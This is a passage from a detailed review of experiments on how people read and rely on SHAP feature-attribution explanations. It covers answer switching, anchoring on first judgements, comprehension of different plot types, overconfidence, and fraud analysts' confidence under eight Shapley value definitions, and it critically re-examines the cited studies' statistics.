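People spent longest on the formats that went with the most switching, the bar chart and text. But among people who saw the same format, the time spent on the final answer had no reliable relationship with switching (odds ratio 1.13, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.32), so there is little support for the idea that these formats were persuasive because people engaged with them. Spillner and colleagues wonder whether the mere presence of an explanation can persuade, much as people may trust a claim more because it comes with a source they never open. Testing this would require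 a group that saw a plausible-looking chart with the wrong SHAP values. If that group switched just as often, the content of the chart could not be what had persuaded them.

### Does answering first make people hold on to their answer?

The longer participants had taken over their initial judgement, the less likely they were to switch (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.97). Spillner and colleagues conclude that people became attached to answers they had thought about in detail. They describe the effect as an 18% fall for every doubling of the time, which is correct only if they used logarithms to base 2. Their other calculations suggest they used natural logarithms, in which case doubling the time reduces the odds of switching by about 13%. This is a modest effect, which would lower a 36% chance of switching to 33%.

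Attachment is only one possible explanation. People who work slowly may also tend to trust their own judgement, or a longer look at the table may have given participants better reasons for their answer. Spillner and colleagues also suggest that a slow initial judgement may be a sign of doubt, but then one would expect slow participants to switch more. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to change it after seeing an AI's advice. Each additional point of confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 lowered the chance of a change by 0.49 percentage points, so 20 more points lowered it by about 10 percentage points.

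Spillner and colleagues report no confidence ratings for each decision, which would have helped separate these explanations. We therefore can't tell whether the bar chart made people more or less sure of the answers they kept. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked people to judge whether photographs showed skin cancer and collected confidence ratings with both answers. They used no feature attributions, but the same procedure would work with SHAP. They also found that people's willingness to follow the AI depended on their first answer, because people preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. Participants in the drop-out task could have felt the same way about failing to help a struggling student, but Spillner and colleagues do not report separately how often people switched to predicting drop-out and how often they switched away from it.

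Simpler tasks without AI provide better evidence that commitment itself affects people. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) showed people two sets of numbers, or two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, and asked them to estimate the average number or direction. Between the two, participants either made a choice about what they had seen so far, such as whether the numbers averaged more than 50, or just pressed a button. They gave the second set or cloud less weight in their final estimate when they had made a choice. The same people did both versions with the same kind of evidence, so the difference can't be due to some people being more stubborn than others.

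People may also look for evidence that supports a choice they have already made. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes an experiment in which participants spent more time looking at the option they had chosen, especially when they were confident, and tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. Readers of a SHAP chart choose where to look, so someone who has predicted that a student will graduate can look mainly at the bars in favour of graduation, even if the chart as a whole points to dropping out.

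*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) bears on whether these effects matter when the new evidence is advice from an AI. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions and confidence scores from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Neither group saw explanations. The final diagnoses agreed with the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second (one-sided p = .04).

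Most findings were plainly absent and left little to disagree about, so even two percentage points is a notable difference. The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's predictions changed their answers in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. If the group that saw the predictions from the start would have disagreed with the AI equally often when working alone, seeing them early removed roughly a fifth of that group's disagreements. This comparison is very rough because there were so few radiologists.

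Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a similar order effect among 278 people rating products. An AI-written summary of customer reviews changed people's ratings more if they saw it before the reviews than after.

Other results suggest that a first answer has less influence on the final one. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge how likely defendants were to be guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was sometimes obviously wrong. In their larger experiment, with 260 people, 21.1% of those who judged the cases before seeing the AI's assessment accepted at least one wrong assessment, compared with 24.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first. The difference was not significant.

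Their smaller experiment shows that people can give up a correct answer without adopting the AI's. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 gave the right answer to the case that the AI got wrong, but only 32 still gave it after seeing the AI's assessment. Ten ended up with the AI's answer, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". The drop-out task had only two possible answers, with no middle option. Someone whose confidence in a prediction of graduation fell from 90% to 55% after seeing the bar chart would count as not having changed their mind.

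People also change numerical answers substantially after seeing an AI's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate alone, then saw the AI's and moved about halfway towards it on average (a weight of advice of 0.51). They gave the AI more weight under time pressure.

If answering first makes people more resistant to advice, they may reject good advice along with bad. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and choose a replacement. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained each suggested replacement by its carbohydrate content and flavour. The researchers designed these explanations to be comparable to SHAP, but they were not SHAP values. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a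 button to see them, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three groups that faced an obstacle. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 56% and 57%, so the obstacle groups must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The published figures imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. The three obstacles did not differ reliably, so the reduction in over-reliance may have come from having time to think rather than from committing to an answer.

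Everyone in the drop-out experiment's four groups recorded an initial judgement, so commitment to that judgement can't explain why people with bar charts switched more than people with predictions alone. But it could still have affected how much difference the charts made. An explanation might matter less to people who see the prediction before forming a view, because they have no answer to hold on to. Spillner and colleagues had another 150 participants who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but left them out of this analysis because they had recorded no initial judgement. The researchers could still check whether highlighting changed how often these participants agreed with the AI. Cau and Spano used this kind of design with 288 people who judged loan applications, and found that feature-based explanations did not make them more accurate.

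## What readers understand and trust in waterfall, force and bar plots

In the drop-out experiment, people who saw a bar chart or a text switched answers most often, but Spillner and colleagues did not test whether people understood the explanations. Other researchers have quizzed people about SHAP charts or asked how far they trusted the model. These studies can show what readers understand, what they misread and whether they notice their mistakes, but not how often they switch answers.

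### Noticing that a model is biased

A clear explanation may well make people trust a model less if the model has a visible fault. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) with a model that favoured men. They trained it to predict income from census data and presented its predictions as loan decisions. In a test, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

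The researchers recruited 438 people on Prolific, most of whom knew little about machine learning. There were six ways of displaying the explanation, and each person saw the same one for all seven loan scenarios. One scenario compared a man and a woman who were identical except for their sex, and only one of them got the loan.

For each scenario, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. They also answered questions about whether the model was fair and how much they trusted it. The scores below are average totals over the seven scenarios. The three scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

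| Display | How it explains a prediction | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME chart | Bars pointing left or right, with a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Bars leading from the baseline to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | A single bar in which features that raise the prediction meet those that lower it | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
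| ELI5 table | Coloured rows of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots | A graph for each feature, showing the prediction if only that feature changed | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule under which the prediction stays the same | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers used the same feature order and contributions in each display, so the scores can be used to compare chart designs but not attribution methods. Comprehension of ceteris-paribus plots was low partly because of questions about which feature matters most. These plots do not directly show this, so people had to estimate it from how much each graph rose and fell.

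People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (r = −0.28), though comprehension accounted for only about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the relationship to perceived bias. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Ten more points of comprehension would therefore go with about 6.3 fewer points of trust. Comprehension had no reliable relationship with trust after the analysis accounted for perceived bias (p = .49).

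People understood the waterfall plot slightly better than the force plot and also trusted the model more when they saw it, so this inverse relationship does not explain the difference in trust between the two SHAP plots. Perceived bias fits the difference better. It was 2.4 points lower with the waterfall plot, which would predict about 5.6 more points of trust, close to the actual 6.2. But the difference may be due to chance, since the reported test (p = .03) shows only that trust differed somewhere among the six displays.

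The correlations also leave open what caused what. People who distrust a model for some other reason may be quicker to call it unfair. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, each comparing two versions of a display or model. None of them used a standard SHAP plot. The first added printed contributions to ceteris-paribus plots, and the other two used a new display that combined parts of several designs. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

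| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing each feature's contribution | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesigning the display to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The paper reports p-values below .001 for all the effects on perceived bias and trust, but several of these effects are too small to produce p-values that low. With about 75 people per group, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would normally give a p-value of about .2. The analysis probably counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios as if they came from different people. There is solid evidence that printed contributions improved comprehension and that people trusted the fairer model more, but much weaker evidence that a redesign can make people trust an equally biased model.

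The fairer model also made different recommendations, which could themselves have raised trust. In the first part of the study, people trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they agreed that it would be right to refuse them one. This difference was 1.26 standard deviations, far larger than any effect on trust in the table. Some people thought that even the fairer model discriminated, just because its inputs included sex and age.

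### Does it help to show that the contributions add up?

If Zhang and colleagues' participants struggled because they had to add up the bars themselves, people should answer questions about sums better with a waterfall plot.

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this. Its 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw SHAP values for a model that predicted Boston house prices from 12 features. Each person saw two houses, each with a different display (a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot), and answered nine questions about each.

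Two of the nine questions asked about the most important features and four about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. The other three were about combining contributions, such as the joint effect of two features. The published regression implies these chances of a right answer for a typical participant, averaged over the order in which people saw the displays:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
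|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Raising or lowering the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combining contributions | 49% | 56% | 40% |

People did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots. On the two harder types of question, they did slightly better with the waterfall plot when they saw it second, after practising on another display, but not when they saw it first. The waterfall layout may not have been much help with the questions asked. It shows the running total from the baseline upwards, but someone who wants the joint effect of two features that are not next to each other still has to add two numbers.

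People answered correctly about 6 percentage points less often with the force plot than with the bar chart. They were also slower when looking for the most important features. Their speed did not clearly differ between the bar chart and the waterfall plot.

Collaris and colleagues asked people to rate how informative each display was, but not to choose a favourite. The force plot got lower ratings than the bar chart, while the waterfall plot's ratings did not differ reliably from the bar chart's (p = .349). People who found a display more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly, but the ratings were not always a good guide to understanding. When the researchers combined this study with a second one, people who reported more knowledge of AI rated the displays as more informative but scored slightly lower.

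The second study tested whether awkward design choices had lowered scores on the SHAP plots. For 279 new participants, the researchers reversed the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the features that raised the price to the right-hand side of the force plot. Neither change clearly improved the scores. The force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller than in the first study, although the evidence for a change was weak. The researchers conclude that the force plot was "consistently worse" and advise against it, but the second study supports this less than the first. They tentatively recommend bar charts, which are simpler and which people understood just as well.

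In Kaufman and colleagues' study, too, participants understood waterfall and force plots about equally well. Some complained that both plots used red for features that raised the chance of a loan and blue for those that lowered it, the opposite of what they expected. Very few found the baseline useful, even though a waterfall plot makes no sense without it.

### The illusion of understanding

People can also misjudge how much they have understood, and psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people rate their understanding of everyday devices highly until they have to explain how the devices work. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion.

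Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red shading marked details that raised the risk, blue shading marked those that lowered it, and pointing at a cell showed its exact SHAP value. Participants could also load more requests or invent one and see how the prediction changed. The website therefore gave them far more information than a single waterfall plot would.

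Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it online by themselves. At each stage they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant also understanding the effects of individual values and how features interact. The average ratings were:

| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
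|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without SHAP values | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's prediction for a borrower, and in the other two they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Participants averaged 2.85 correct answers when they took the test with a researcher and 2.66 when they took it online. Guessing would average 1.86.

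Taking the test did not lower people's ratings of their own understanding. The online group's ratings fell only when participants saw how many answers they had got wrong. In the group with a researcher, ratings had already fallen when participants tried to write down how the model worked. They spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group, which may be why they noticed the gaps in their knowledge. Asking people to explain a model may therefore correct their self-assessment only if they make a serious effort.

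The experiment shows overconfidence more clearly than it shows that SHAP caused it. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any SHAP values. No group spent the extra time exploring the predictions without SHAP values, so the rise to 4.75 could have come from spending longer with the table. Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so the effect of those values on the scores is unknown. Almost anyone would lower their rating after learning that they had got about five of eight questions wrong, whatever kind of explanation they had seen.

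*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, in a hospital setting. Each clinician did eight assessments using a sepsis tool's results for real patients. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%), and all 30 preferred the version of the tool with SHAP values.

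They also reported in all 240 assessments that the SHAP values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. These must include the five in which they misread the values, so the rating can't be used to tell who understood them. In *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues describe a sepsis tool they developed, which appears to be the same one. At least 13 people are authors of both papers, so an independent test would be valuable.

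The medical students in Rago and colleagues' study did far worse than the clinicians when asked what a SHAP chart's percentages meant. The clinicians had more experience, but the difference in questions may explain more of the gap. A reader can easily see that a high heart rate raised a patient's score and still not know what the "12%" beside it is a percentage of.

### What people infer that the chart does not show

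A reader can also understand everything on a chart and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on their understanding and on whether they drew such conclusions. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. One was a bar chart of feature importance for the whole model, which did not use SHAP values. Its bars showed how much the model relied on each feature but not whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk.

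For each explanation, participants judged one statement that could be settled from it and one that could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". With the bar chart, 68% were right about the first kind of statement. One statement of the second kind was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The correct answer is "cannot infer", because the bars don't show the direction of an effect, but fewer than 39% of participants chose it for statements of this kind.

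Participants who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right. Participants were also much less accurate about what the chart left out than about what it showed, but about equally confident. Across the four explanations, those who scored well on what the explanations showed were not reliably better at recognising what was missing.

People may have answered from what they knew about diabetes instead of from the chart. A SHAP waterfall plot would prevent this mistake about one patient's prediction because it shows direction, but it can lead readers to a similar one. Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to a predicted house price if a feature increased. SHAP values alone don't show this, yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. This misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the low scores on questions about raising or lowering the price.

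An invented example shows how far wrong such an inference can go. Suppose a linear model takes 2,000 dollars off a house's price for each point on a crime index. The average index is 4, and this house is in an area with an index of 1. The SHAP value for crime is then

$$-2{,}000\times(1-4)=+6{,}000$$

The bar is positive because the area has less crime than average. Someone who takes it to mean that more crime would raise the price has the effect backwards. If the index rose to 2, the price would fall by 2,000 dollars and the SHAP value would drop but stay positive, at +4,000. Most readers would avoid this error because they know that crime makes houses less attractive, but they couldn't rely on such knowledge with an unfamiliar feature.

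For a more complicated model, even a reader who knows how SHAP works cannot predict from one chart how changing a feature would affect the prediction. Extra rooms might raise a predicted price only up to a point, or only in some neighbourhoods. Chromik and colleagues' participants had this problem when they tried to work out general rules. Some assumed that a feature's effect would always run in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it did not. Others noticed that two features together went with a high risk but missed that a third, such as gender, was also involved.

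The clinicians' 98% is evidence that they could read the chart correctly, meaning they knew what each feature contributed to the prediction. The lenders' 2.7 correct answers out of eight measure how well they understood the model, meaning whether they could tell what it would predict if the case were different. The two results are compatible because a person can read every SHAP value in a table and still be unable to predict the model's output for the next case.

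### From comprehension to revision

Readers scored similarly on bar charts and waterfall plots, which suggests that replacing one with the other would not improve comprehension enough to have much effect on how often people switch their answers. The change could still affect switching for other reasons, for example if a waterfall plot looks more authoritative. Spillner and colleagues did not compare their bar chart with a waterfall plot, so their results cannot show whether it does.

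Readers who understand a chart better will probably switch more or less often depending on what it shows them. Suppose a loan officer is inclined to approve a woman's application, but the biased model recommends refusing it. An officer who understands the chart has a good reason not to switch if the longest bar is for the applicant's sex, but a reason to switch if it is for a debt the officer had overlooked. A clearer chart could improve both decisions while lowering the switch rate in the first case and raising it in the second.

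Lower trust could also do harm if the officer starts to reject all of the model's recommendations, including those in which sex played little part. Kaufman and colleagues analysed trust mainly as a total over the seven scenarios, which does not show whether people distrusted only the suspicious recommendations.

Trust ratings don't reliably predict behaviour. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes accept recommendations from a model they distrust. Conversely, in a study by Bauer and colleagues, LIME explanations made investors rely less on the AI without lowering their estimate of its accuracy.

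The effect on people's confidence in their decisions is even more speculative. The online lenders felt they understood the model better after exploring SHAP values, and people who misread the feature-importance chart were surer of their reading than those who recognised its limits. Someone who falsely believes they understand might switch to the model's answer and feel certain about it, or feel certain enough to overrule the model. But these ratings are about the chart or the model, and a person can be sure what a chart means but still be unsure whether the applicant will repay.

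An experiment could test whether understanding a waterfall plot helps people revise their answers. It would show some participants the model's prediction with a waterfall plot and others the prediction alone, then quiz the first group on waterfall plots for new cases. If understanding helps, high scorers on the quiz should reject more of the model's wrong predictions than low scorers, without rejecting more of its right ones. The researchers would also need to account for general ability, because people who are good at reading charts may be better at judging loans even without a chart.

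## Fraud analysts' confidence under eight kinds of Shapley explanation

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants review 3,735 cases, either without an explanation or with SHAP values calculated in one of eight ways, and asked how confident they were in their decisions. Some of the eight methods made people more confident, but none reliably made them more accurate. The researchers see a severe risk of automation bias, which Romeo and Conti define in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations.

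### Three analysts and two earlier experiments

The study follows two earlier experiments on fraud review. Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro, of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, worked on all three.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional analysts approve or decline payments to an online retailer. A model scored each payment for risk, and the analysts reviewed those with intermediate scores, where the model was less certain. They worked first with the payment's details alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

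The researchers chose a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare will approve most payments, and so miss many of the frauds in a sample like this. With the score, the analysts caught only 25% of the frauds, and their accuracy was 51%, about the same as chance. The researchers asked whether the explanations were useful, but not how confident the analysts were in their decisions.

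Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2024, ran a new version with the same three analysts. They made several changes:

- They kept the real fraud rate of about 15%.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
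- Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.
- Analysts rated their confidence in every condition.
- Two new conditions had fake explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The researchers also measured mistakes in money. They assumed that missing a 100-dollar fraud cost the retailer 300 dollars, while blocking a genuine 100-dollar payment cost only 80, because the customer might pay another way and would probably come back. Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

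The main results of the two experiments were:

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | "Sure" of decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 24% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 27% |

The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The two experiments agree more closely on SHAP than their authors suggest. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. In the second experiment, SHAP had no reliable effect on accuracy or cost, and it slowed analysts by 16 seconds per payment.

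SHAP could still have made analysts worse at catching fraud, because the experiment was too small to rule this out. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP added. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 5.

SHAP had little effect on confidence. The share of decisions in which analysts gave their confidence the top rating of 5 rose from 24% with the score alone to 27% with SHAP, with an interval for the change of about −2 to +8 percentage points. The share was 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, both reliably higher than with the score alone. But the analysts worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation, so practice alone may have made them more confident later on.

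Practice alone can't explain the differences in confidence, because the fake explanations came last and confidence with them was about as low as with the score alone. The analysts evidently noticed that the listed features made no sense. Yet they did not pass more of these payments to a senior colleague. They passed on 1.2% of cases with random features and 1.6% with irrelevant ones, compared with 2.2% with the score alone and 3.2% with SHAP. One analyst said in an interview that when an explanation made no sense, they stopped using it and worked faster.

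### What stands in for an absent feature

A SHAP calculation needs a replacement value for each absent feature, and the online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes sampling that value from a reference dataset. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight choices of replacement, only some of which use real data.

Suppose someone pays 600 dollars from an account opened yesterday, and the model adds one point of risk for every 20 dollars. The table shows how the risk score changes when the model receives the amount after every other detail of the payment. The dollar figures are invented.

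| Definition | What stands in for the amount | Average stand-in | Effect of the real amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | $0 | +30 |
| Mean baseline | The average amount | $100 | +25 |
| Uniform | Any amount from 0 to 2,000 dollars, all equally likely | $1,000 | −20 |
| Marginal | Amounts from past payments | $100 | +25 |
| Joint-marginal | Amounts from past payments, drawn separately from any other absent feature | $100 | +25 |
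| Conditional | Amounts from past payments by similar accounts | $500 | +5 |
| Counterfactual | The amount in an altered version of this payment that the model would approve | $200 | +20 |
| Filtered conditional | Amounts from past payments with scores in a chosen range, here low ones | $60 | +27 |

This is one of the many comparisons that a SHAP value averages, but it shows how much the definitions can differ. With the uniform definition, paying 600 dollars counts in the customer's favour because half of the imaginary payments exceed 1,000 dollars. With the conditional definition, the amount hardly matters because new accounts in this example usually make large payments. An analyst who saw only the bar would not know which comparison it represented.

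The marginal and joint-marginal definitions differ only when two or more features are absent. If both the amount and the item are missing, the marginal definition takes both from the same past payment, such as 700 dollars for a phone. Despite its name, the joint-marginal definition ignores which values occur together and draws each one separately, so it may pair 700 dollars with a song download.

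The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the SHAP values for all eight definitions. Using the same technique throughout makes the comparison fairer, because differences between software packages can't affect it. But the estimates were more accurate for some definitions than others. The feature with the longest bar matched the one in a slower, more careful calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline and the filtered conditional definition, 63% for the conditional one and only 53% for the counterfactual one. The top feature in a counterfactual chart was therefore wrong almost half the time by that definition's own standard, so the results for it may be weak evidence of how people would respond to accurate counterfactual values.

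### Reviewing a case

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. The others were not typical of the public, since 18 of the 37 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high and 25 had experience with Shapley explanations. Between 20 and 30 people worked on each of the five datasets, and most reported no special knowledge of its subject.

One dataset contained real card payments, and the others concerned loans, home-equity credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and how it compared with other scores. The explanation was a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values, with short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up all the facts of the case. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation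 as clear or confusing.

Each person saw cases under different conditions in random order, without being told which definition was in use. This design compares explanations better than the fixed sequence in the earlier experiments. Each person did about 100 reviews, so differences in how confident or cautious people generally are should largely cancel out. The layout was the same for all eight definitions, so differences between them should come from the features, bars and sentences shown.

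Participants recorded only one decision per case, so the study can compare cases with and without explanations but can't show whether an explanation changed someone's answer or confidence on a given case.

### Confidence rose most with three definitions

This table gives odds ratios from the researchers' regression, which adjusted for dataset, model, case difficulty and participant experience. The ratios for confidence and accuracy compare each explanation with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. The 95% intervals for confidence follow from the published standard errors.

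| Definition | Confidence (95% interval) | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1.58 (1.23 to 2.02) | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.55 (1.20 to 2.00) | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Mean baseline | 1.49 (1.16 to 1.91) | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Filtered conditional | 1.30 (1.02 to 1.65) | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Zero baseline | 1.20 (0.94 to 1.53) | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.20 (0.92 to 1.56) | 1.19 | 1.52 |
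| Marginal | 1.11 (0.87 to 1.42) | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Uniform | 1.02 (0.79 to 1.31) | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Suppose people rate their confidence as strong in 30% of decisions without an explanation. A conditional explanation, with an odds ratio of 1.58, would raise this to about 40% (interval 35% to 46%). The regression applies the same ratio to the odds of being at least moderately confident, so if 20% of ratings were weak without an explanation, about 14% would be weak with a conditional one. The uniform definition would leave the share of strong ratings at about 30%.

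The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is stronger than these figures justify. All eight odds ratios are above 1, but four of the intervals include 1. The text singles out the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline definitions, whose results would remain significant after a correction for making eight comparisons. The interval for the filtered conditional definition also lies just above 1, but that result would not remain significant after the correction.

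The eight estimates above 1 are also weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because they all share one comparison group. Unusually low ratings in that group would raise all eight odds ratios at once. If explanations had no effect and the nine groups were about the same size, the group without explanations would still have the lowest confidence one time in nine.

The ranking of the definitions is uncertain too. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the conditional and uniform definitions, but it could explain the gap between the conditional and filtered conditional ones. The mean baseline also did much better than the marginal and joint-marginal definitions, which is odd because all three give the same SHAP values for a linear model. One of the study's two kinds of model was logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds. If the explanations were in log-odds, the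 three charts for that model should have looked the same apart from small estimation errors. The whole difference in confidence would then have to come from the other model, a collection of decision trees, or from chance.

As a rough outside check, the rise from 24% to 27% with SHAP in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment is an odds ratio of about 1.17, close to the joint-marginal and marginal results here. Both experiments are compatible with a small effect of SHAP on confidence, and a larger effect for particular ways of calculating SHAP values.

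### Why would some explanations inspire more confidence?

The researchers tested whether measurable properties of an explanation predicted people's confidence. People were less confident when the SHAP values were concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that people prefer such explanations.

The chart always had four bars, so a concentrated explanation probably looked like one long bar and three short ones. When contributions are spread more evenly, the bars are closer in length and can look like four good reasons. The conditional definition tends to spread contributions among features that go together. If new accounts usually make large payments, it can give account age credit for what it reveals about payment size. An analyst might then count the same reason twice and become too confident, much as the investors in Bauer and colleagues' study counted competitiveness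 twice.

This is speculation, and the results for the uniform definition do not fit it. Its explanations were nearly as spread out as the conditional ones, but people were no more confident with them than without an explanation. They might have found the bars less believable because the uniform definition compares each case with imaginary ones that may be far from normal.

The model's uncertainty had a larger effect on confidence than any of the explanations. The regression measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the model puts the probability of risk at 50%. Each additional unit of entropy multiplied the odds of higher confidence by 0.44, enough to reduce strong ratings from 30% to about 16%. The comparison with the explanations depends somewhat on the scale used for entropy. On the usual scale with the smallest range, entropy runs from 0, when the model is certain, to only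 0.69, when it puts the probability at 50%. Moving across that range would still change the odds by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.58 for the conditional explanation.

People who saw a score near 50% had good reason to hesitate, and they still hesitated when given explanations. The researchers do not report whether explanations affected confidence more in these uncertain cases than in the clear ones, though a rise in confidence would matter more where the model's score was little help.

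Professional analysts were not reliably more or less confident than the other participants (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.39). This comparison of overall confidence does not test whether explanations affected professionals differently, and five professionals would be too few to determine that.

### Clear explanations and correct decisions

Analysts did not always feel most confident with the explanations they found clearest. The joint-marginal definition ranked clearest but raised the odds of higher confidence by only an estimated 20%, which could be due to chance. Filtered conditional explanations were among the most confusing, yet analysts who saw them were, if anything, more confident than those who saw no explanation. The conditional and counterfactual definitions scored above average on both clarity and confidence.

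People found some kinds of explanation much clearer than others. If they called an average explanation clear 70% of the time, they would call explanations using the joint-marginal definition clear about 78% of the time and those using the zero baseline about 57%. The zero baseline also increased the typical decision time by 16%. Zero is a natural stand-in for some features but a strange one for others, such as a person's age, which may be why the zero-baseline charts puzzled people.

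The researchers recommend that designers use the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional definitions for clarity, but in the same sentence they warn against the conditional one because it inflates confidence. They do not mention the mean baseline in this warning, although its effect on confidence was almost as large.

None of the definitions reliably changed accuracy. The estimated odds ratios range from 0.76 for the marginal definition to 1.19 for the joint-marginal one, and every interval includes 1. The intervals are also wide. For the conditional definition, the interval is 0.68 to 1.44, so people who were right 80% of the time without an explanation could be right anywhere from 73% to 85% of the time with one. The study gives fairly good evidence that conditional explanations raised confidence, but weak evidence about whether they helped or harmed decisions. In Cohen and colleagues'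 visual puzzles, confidence also rose after the explanations appeared, but accuracy did not.

Extra confidence could be appropriate. Suppose that people were right in 80% of cases but felt strongly confident in only 30%, and that an explanation raised the strongly confident share to 40%. Confidence would become a better guide to which decisions to check if the additional strong ratings all went to correct decisions, but a worse one if they went mainly to wrong decisions. The researchers do not report how accurate strongly confident decisions were with and without explanations, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was appropriate.

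### Did the explanations cause automation bias?

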